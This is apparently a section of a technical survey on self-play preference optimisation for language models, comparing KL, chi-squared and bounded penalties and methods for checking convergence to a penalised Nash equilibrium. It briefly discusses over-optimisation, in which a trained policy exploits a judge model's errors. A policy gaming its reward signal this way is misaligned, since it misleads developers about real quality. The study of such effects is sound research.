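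In a nine-round run of SPPO without a penalty, the length-adjusted win rate peaked at 29.2% in round 3 and fell to 24.5% by round 9, while the average length grew from 1,802 to 3,402 characters. Tang and colleagues suspect *over-optimisation*, in which a policy exploits the judge's mistakes. If that explained the gap between the penalised and unpenalised models after three rounds, PairRM, the judge used in training, should have preferred the unpenalised model. But it preferred the model trained with the mixed penalty in 57% of comparisons on validation prompts. The penalty therefore seems to have helped the policy score better with both PairRM and AlpacaEval's judge.

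The chi-squared result is weak evidence about the divergence as defined above, because Tang and colleagues clipped its gradient at 10 to keep training stable. Clipping weakens the penalty where it differs most from the reverse KL.

### INPO with and without the KL term

Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler test with INPO, setting $\tau$ to zero but keeping the KL term that limits each step. They trained a supervised model based on Llama-3-8B for three rounds, with new prompts in each. One pair of runs used a Bradley-Terry reward model as the judge, and the other used a preference model.

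| judge | KL penalty | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward model | no | 35.4 | 33.6 | 8.10 |
| reward model | yes | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| preference model | no | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 |
| preference model | yes | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

All six comparisons favour the penalty, but Zhang and colleagues overstate the result when they call it "a clear margin". The gains on the first two benchmarks are between 1.0 and 2.2 points, and sampling error alone is roughly 2 points for each score. The six comparisons also come from only two pairs of trained models.

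The choice of judge had a larger effect than the penalty, changing the AlpacaEval score by 5.0 points with the penalty and 6.2 points without it. Even without the penalty, INPO with the preference model scored 8.8 points higher than SPPO, which scored 32.8%. The penalty is therefore not the main source of INPO's lead, at least over three rounds, which give a policy little time to drift.

### The case for chi-squared when the data are fixed

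The strictness of chi-squared is an advantage when a developer has to rely on a fixed set of comparisons. Suppose a reward model learns from responses drawn from the reference, and let $e(y)$ be its error on response $y$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|e(y)| \;\le\; \sqrt{1+2\chi^2(\pi,\mu)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\,e(y)^2}.$$

The chi-squared divergence thus limits how much the error can grow when the policy moves away from the reference. In the first two rows of the divergence table, the growth factor rises from about 3.3 to 100, while the reverse KL rises only from 0.37 to 1.06. Huang and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation.

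Their method, χPO, modifies DPO, which trains a policy on comparisons by treating $\tau$ times a response's log-ratio as its score. χPO adds the ratio itself, so the score becomes

$$\tau\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right).$$

This corresponds to a sum of chi-squared and reverse KL penalties. The logarithm is included because a pure chi-squared penalty can set a probability to zero, and the formula that turns probabilities into scores then fails.

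For example, the reference policy might give a decent response half the time and each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One rare response is excellent and the other is terrible, but the data may well contain neither, so the fitted model may give each the other's score. If it does, with $n = 1{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the KL-penalised policy gives the terrible response about 96% of the time, while χPO's penalty limits it to about 1%. If the scores were correct, χPO's penalty would also limit the excellent response to about 1%.

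Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using GPT-4o as the judge and three seeds. The win rates against a baseline were:

| $\tau$ | passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

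χPO is much less sensitive to poor settings, but at their best settings the two methods do about equally well. Equal values of $\tau$ also do not mean equal restraint, because χPO has an additional penalty.

Preference games are harder because, as in the earlier offline guarantee, the data must also cover comparisons with rivals. With Bradley-Terry preferences, χPO competes with any policy that the data cover well, but Huang and colleagues prove that no method can do the same for general preferences. They construct two games with different preference tables. The data cover an equilibrium policy of each game well, yet a learner cannot use them to tell which table is the true one, however many comparisons it has. On at least one of the tables, the learned policy's expected exploitability is at least 1/32, so some rival wins about 53% of the time.

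The version for games, Iterative χPO, fits a preference model and then runs self-play with the combined penalty. It comes close to an equilibrium of the original game if some nearly best reply to the learned policy stays close enough to the reference for the data to cover it. The guarantee applies to a policy chosen at random from all those produced during training, so the method has the same storage problem as other average-iterate methods.

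In RSPO's later test, the chi-squared penalty did worse than the reverse KL. This finding does not contradict the argument for χPO, because RSPO collected new responses in every round. But PairRM stayed fixed, so its errors far from its training data could still have affected the result.

### Penalties with an upper bound

Some divergences have an upper bound. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* averages the KL divergences of $\pi$ and $\mu$ from their equal mixture and never exceeds $\log 2$. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities and never exceeds 1.

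Nash-MD, MTPO, INPO, MPO, COMAL and Nash Prox all penalise the reverse KL, which is unbounded, as are the three divergences in RSPO's experiments. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) takes two bounded divergences, Jensen-Shannon and total variation, but uses them to separate high-reward responses from low-reward ones. Its method trains a single policy rather than playing a game, and the reference still enters through the log-ratio. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues) extends DPO to other divergences from the reference, but also for a single policy.

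A bounded penalty would remove the extreme gradients. For the response with a log-ratio of 200, the Jensen-Shannon multiplier at $\tau = 0.05$ is about 0.017 instead of 10. However, a bounded penalty would also constrain the policy much less. In the running example at $\tau = 0.1$, the Jensen-Shannon penalty never exceeds 0.07, while switching from response 2 to response 1 gains 0.4 in win rate. The equilibrium gives response 1 about 99.97% of the time with either reference. With a total variation penalty, the equilibrium always gives response 1 if $\tau$ is below 0.4 and copies the reference if $\tau$ is above 0.4.

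No penalty with a ceiling that holds for every reference can meet RSPO's convergence condition. The condition means that $R$ minus the negative entropy is convex, and a convex function lies above its tangent at $\mu$. If $R$ is zero at the reference and never negative, it follows that

$$R(\pi,\mu) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu),$$

and the right side can be arbitrarily large. The Jensen-Shannon penalty is strictly convex, so it still gives a unique equilibrium, but its curvature with respect to $\pi(y)$ is only

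$$\frac{\tau}{2}\cdot\frac{\mu(y)}{\pi(y)\left(\pi(y)+\mu(y)\right)}.$$

For a response that the policy gives 10% of the time and the reference gives one time in a million, the penalty's curvature is about 200,000 times smaller than that of the reverse KL, so the penalty does very little to stop cycling there.

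## Checking that a run has reached its equilibrium

After training, a developer has a policy, a reference and a judge, but not the equilibrium to compare the policy with. The developer can instead measure either the policy's exploitability in the penalised game or the spread of its *residuals*. If the policy gives every response some probability, both quantities are zero at the penalised equilibrium and positive everywhere else. They are easy to compute for a short list of responses, but for a language model they require sampling, which can make even an untrained model appear to have converged.

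### A formula for penalised exploitability

Penalised exploitability is what the best reply to $\pi$ gains over an even result. The rival chooses $\pi'$ to maximise $P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu)$, and the best-reply calculation from the section on the objective gives the maximum as $\tau \log Z$. The rival also receives the credit $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu)$, which it cannot influence. Adding the credit and subtracting 1/2 gives

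$$E_\tau(\pi) = \tau \log \sum_y \mu(y)\exp\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi)}{\tau}\right) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) - \frac12.$$

By the same calculation, a player who uses $\pi$ instead of the best reply $q$ loses exactly $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,q)$. Playing $\pi$ against itself earns 1/2, so the loss is also the rival's gain:

$$E_\tau(\pi) = \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,q).$$

Papers that report the duality gap instead give twice this value.

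In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\pi = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, the win rates of rock, paper and scissors against $\pi$ are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. The average of $e^5$, $e^7$ and $e^3$ is about 422, so the first term of the formula is about 0.604. The divergence from the reference is about 0.148, which adds 0.015 after multiplying by $\tau$. Subtracting 1/2 leaves 0.119.

In the original game, the exploitability is 0.2 because a rival can play paper every time. The penalised rival gains less because the KL penalty for moving away from the reference reduces its payoff.

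### The residual test

The residual of a response is

$$r(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} - \frac{P(y \succ \pi)}{\tau}.$$

At the penalised equilibrium, the fixed-point formula makes the residual the same for every response. The spread $s$, the largest residual minus the smallest, therefore measures the error. In the example:

| | $\pi(y)$ | best reply $q(y)$ | log-ratio | win rate$/\tau$ | residual |
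|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0.6 | 0.117 | 0.59 | 5 | −4.41 |
| **paper** | 0.2 | 0.867 | −0.51 | 7 | −7.51 |
| **scissors** | 0.2 | 0.016 | −0.51 | 3 | −3.51 |

The spread is 4.0. Paper and scissors have the same log-ratio, although their win rates imply log-ratios that differ by 4. The policy gives the response with the lowest residual, here paper, too rarely compared with the best reply.

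A small spread over all responses guarantees that the policy is close to the equilibrium. Subtract the equilibrium formula from the definition of the residual and take the inner product with $\pi - \pi^*$. The win rates cancel, as they did in the sensitivity argument, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi) = \langle \pi-\pi^*,\, r\rangle \le \frac{s}{2}\,\|\pi-\pi^*\|_1.$$

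The left side is at least $\|\pi-\pi^*\|_1^2$, so $\|\pi-\pi^*\|_1 \le s/2$. If the spread is 0.2, at most five percentage points of probability would have to move to reach the equilibrium. If the spread is 4, the bound is 2, which any two policies satisfy, although the policy in the example is 0.53 from the equilibrium by this measure. Hoeffding's lemma also gives $E_\tau(\pi) \le \tau s^2/8$, a bound of 0.2 in the example.

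Tiapkin and colleagues use the same idea in their proximal point method. They multiply half the spread by the subgame's total penalty strength and count the subgame as solved when the square of the product is small enough.

The residual test can detect errors that barely increase exploitability. Suppose the reference plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, but has two wordings for rock and uses one three times as often as the other. A policy that uses both wordings equally often and otherwise matches the reference has a penalised exploitability of only 0.0005 at $\tau = 0.01$, but its residual spread is 1.1.

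### Why both checks are hard for language models

Nobody can sum over every possible text, so a developer has to estimate the first term of the exploitability formula from samples of $\mu$. The weights $\exp(P(y \succ \pi)/\tau)$ can differ by a factor of up to $e^{1/\tau}$, which is about 22,000 at $\tau = 0.1$ and about $3\times10^{43}$ at $\tau = 0.01$. A single response missing from the sample can therefore outweigh all the sampled responses combined.

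This happens in the earlier example where nine people in ten prefer response 1 and the reference gives it one time in a million. At $\tau = 0.02$ the equilibrium gives response 1 more than 99% of the time. If training never started, the policy is still the reference, and its penalised exploitability is about 0.124. But 10,000 samples from the reference have a 99% chance of containing only response 2, and the estimate is then zero.

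The residual test fails in the same way. Samples from the policy contain only response 2, so the measured spread is zero, even though the residual of response 1 is 20 lower.

Still, the residual test has a practical advantage, because a developer can compute the log-ratio of any text, even text the policy is unlikely to write. The test set can therefore include answers from people, other models and high-temperature sampling. One good answer with a much lower residual than the rest is enough to show that the policy has not converged.

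A developer can also train a rival against a frozen copy of the policy, using ordinary RLHF with the win rate as the score. The rival's gain in the penalised game is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, and it is below the true value by $\tau$ times the rival's KL divergence from the best reply. A gain of zero therefore doesn't show that the policy has reached equilibrium, since the rival may have been badly trained.

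### Noise in the win rates

The two models give log-ratios exactly, but the win rates are estimates from a limited number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons per response, the standard error of a win rate can be 0.05. Dividing by $\tau = 0.05$ turns this into a standard error of 1 in the residual, so the largest of many residuals will be far above the smallest even at the equilibrium.

Exploitability in the original game, without the KL penalty, has a similar problem, because taking a maximum over estimated payoffs introduces bias (Gemp, Marris and Piliouras, 2023, *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*). In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy has an exploitability of zero. But if we estimate each move's win rate from the same 100 sampled opponent moves, counting a tie as half a win, the best move appears to gain about 0.04 on average. With a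 single sample, the apparent gain is 0.5, because some move always beats the sampled one.

They avoid this by measuring the squared length of the payoff gradient, after removing the part that would change the total probability. Squaring one noisy estimate would again introduce bias, so they multiply two independent estimates. The method also works with the KL penalty, because the gradient of the penalised payoff is $-\tau r(y)$ plus a constant.

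For a language model, one would draw two responses from the policy, estimate the difference between their residuals twice with separate opponents, and multiply the two estimates. Half the average of this product over many pairs is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the residuals under $\pi$. Near the equilibrium, penalised exploitability is about $\tau/2$ times this variance. In the example above, where the policy is not very near the equilibrium, the approximation gives 0.094, while the exact value is 0.119.

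The online IPO training loss cannot replace this check, although it also contains squared differences of log-ratios. Its target comes from a single comparison between the two responses, so the loss stays large at the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors at $\tau = 0.1$, with a judge who breaks ties at random, the loss is 25 at the equilibrium and 25.6 at $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. Zhou and colleagues use a version of the loss that compares both responses with other opponents. With exact win rates, this version equals the average squared difference between residuals and reaches zero at the equilibrium.

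All of these checks also treat the judge's preferences as correct. If each preference probability can be off by $\varepsilon$, the judge's errors alone can create a residual spread of $2\varepsilon/\tau$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\tau = 0.05$, that spread is 0.8, so there is little point in training further to push it much lower.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, in which the rival chooses its policy and also the preference probabilities, which must lie within a set around the estimates. Substituting the rival's best reply gives a formula much like the one for exploitability, but the remaining search over preference probabilities is hard in general, so the paper solves an approximation. Repeating the residual test with a second judge takes much less work but offers no guarantee.

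### Signs that something has gone wrong

**Oscillating win rates** suggest that the step size is too large for the penalty. The best way to see the oscillation is to compare the latest model with checkpoints of different ages. When unpenalised self-play circles the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors with $\eta = 1$, the current policy beats the policy from about 5 steps ago, roughly ties with the one from 11 steps ago and loses to the one from about 16 steps ago. A converging run can show the same pattern, but the margins shrink over time.

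A flat curve doesn't prove that a run has converged either. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model with MPO, its win rate against the reference stayed between 57.2% and 58.9% for six epochs, then jumped to 71.9% in the seventh and fell to 66.3% by the tenth. MPO periodically replaces its frozen opponent and reference, which might explain the jump.

**Exploitability that rises and falls** is less worrying, since it can happen in a run that converges, but successive peaks should get lower. If penalised exploitability approaches zero while original exploitability levels off above zero, the solver has solved the penalised game, and the remaining exploitability is due to the penalty. If penalised exploitability also levels off above zero, the likely causes are noise, a step size that is too large or, in Nash-MD, a fixed blend weight.

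Smaller steps should also reduce the effect of noise. Zhou and colleagues' bound for noisy Nash-MD has a term that grows as the steps shrink, but they add the noise at full size in each step. In the actual update, the noise is multiplied by the step size $\eta$.

A policy is not at the penalised equilibrium if any of its log-ratios to the reference is above $1/\tau$ or below $-1/(2\tau)$. Checking this requires no preference comparisons. Values outside these limits suggest that fitting errors have accumulated or that training started far from the reference. Log-ratios within the limits are only weak evidence of equilibrium, because a policy that is spiralling away from it can stay within them.

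Plotting log-ratios against win rates can also expose mistakes in the code. At the equilibrium the points lie on a line with slope $1/\tau$. A straight line with half that slope means the run has solved a game with twice the intended penalty, as the misstated online IPO target would cause. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in version 0.13.0 of TRL, a training library, where the Nash-MD trainer sampled from the wrong policy when the model used adapters.

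If results change with the seed, at least one run has not converged, because the penalised game has only one equilibrium. Win rates may not show the difference, so it is better to compare the log-probabilities that two trained models assign to each other's responses. Leal's runs that looked converged but had settled in the wrong place were detected this way, because their endpoints were scattered.

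As a safeguard, Leal first tested the solver on a case with a known answer. With a uniform reference, each game had to reach a median exploitability below 0.001 and a standard deviation below 0.01 in the position of the endpoint. Five of the six games failed with the default settings, so Leal reduced their step size. A developer could likewise run the training code on a small game before using it on a language model.

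Some of the scatter in endpoints across seeds may come from the network rather than the game. In Kuhn poker, Leal found that an attention network's endpoints varied about 1.6 times as much as those of a simpler network of similar size, though the average endpoint did not clearly differ.

### Why a win rate against the reference is not enough

In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, every policy wins half the time against the reference, including one that always plays rock. With the rock-heavy reference $(1/2, 1/4, 1/4)$, a policy that always plays paper scores highest, winning 62.5% of the time against it, but always loses to scissors. The penalised equilibrium at $\tau = 0.1$ wins only about 51% of the time against the same reference.

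The language model experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows a milder version of the problem. They used the reference win rate to select the two best checkpoints of each method, then compared the selected models directly:

| | against the reference | against Nash-MD, epoch 8 | against Nash-MD, epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash-MD, epoch 8** | 72.8% | – | – |
| **Nash-MD, epoch 10** | 72.9% | – | – |
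| **MPO, epoch 7** | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.7% |
| **MPO, epoch 8** | 70.2% | 51.7% | 50.8% |

MPO scores lower than Nash-MD against the reference but beats Nash-MD in all four direct comparisons. The margins are small. Each figure comes from 1,000 pairs of responses to only 100 prompts, so the standard error is up to 1.6 points if the pairs are independent and could be larger if they are not.

MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the reference, so there is no cycle, although Zhou and colleagues call this behaviour non-transitive. The figures do conflict with a single Bradley-Terry score for each model, which would predict that MPO at epoch 7 wins 48.9% against Nash-MD at epoch 8. This conflict does not show that scores can't describe preferences between individual responses. Each model produces many different responses, and averaging over them can create such a pattern even when every response has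 a fixed score.

The language model experiment by Tiapkin and colleagues has tighter error bars. Online IPO and online DPO tied in their scores against the fine-tuned model, but online DPO beat online IPO head-to-head by more than the margin of error. When two models both beat a weak opponent almost every time, it is hard to tell from those scores which model is better.

Comparing many models directly is more informative, because a model's win rate against the strongest rival among them gives a lower bound on its original exploitability. EGPO at epoch 5 beat Nash-MD at epoch 8 in 56.0% of comparisons, which means the Nash-MD model has an exploitability of at least about 0.06, apart from sampling error. None of the selected models from other methods beat EGPO at epoch 8, but a model outside the pool might.

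The win rate against the reference becomes more useful when the developer also measures the divergence. Treating the reference as a rival gives

$$E_\tau(\pi) \ge \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) - \left[P(\pi \succ \mu) - \frac12\right].$$

EGPO's best checkpoint had a 77.4% win rate against the reference policy with $\tau = 0.1$. At that win rate, a KL divergence from the reference above 2.74 would show that the policy is not the penalised equilibrium.
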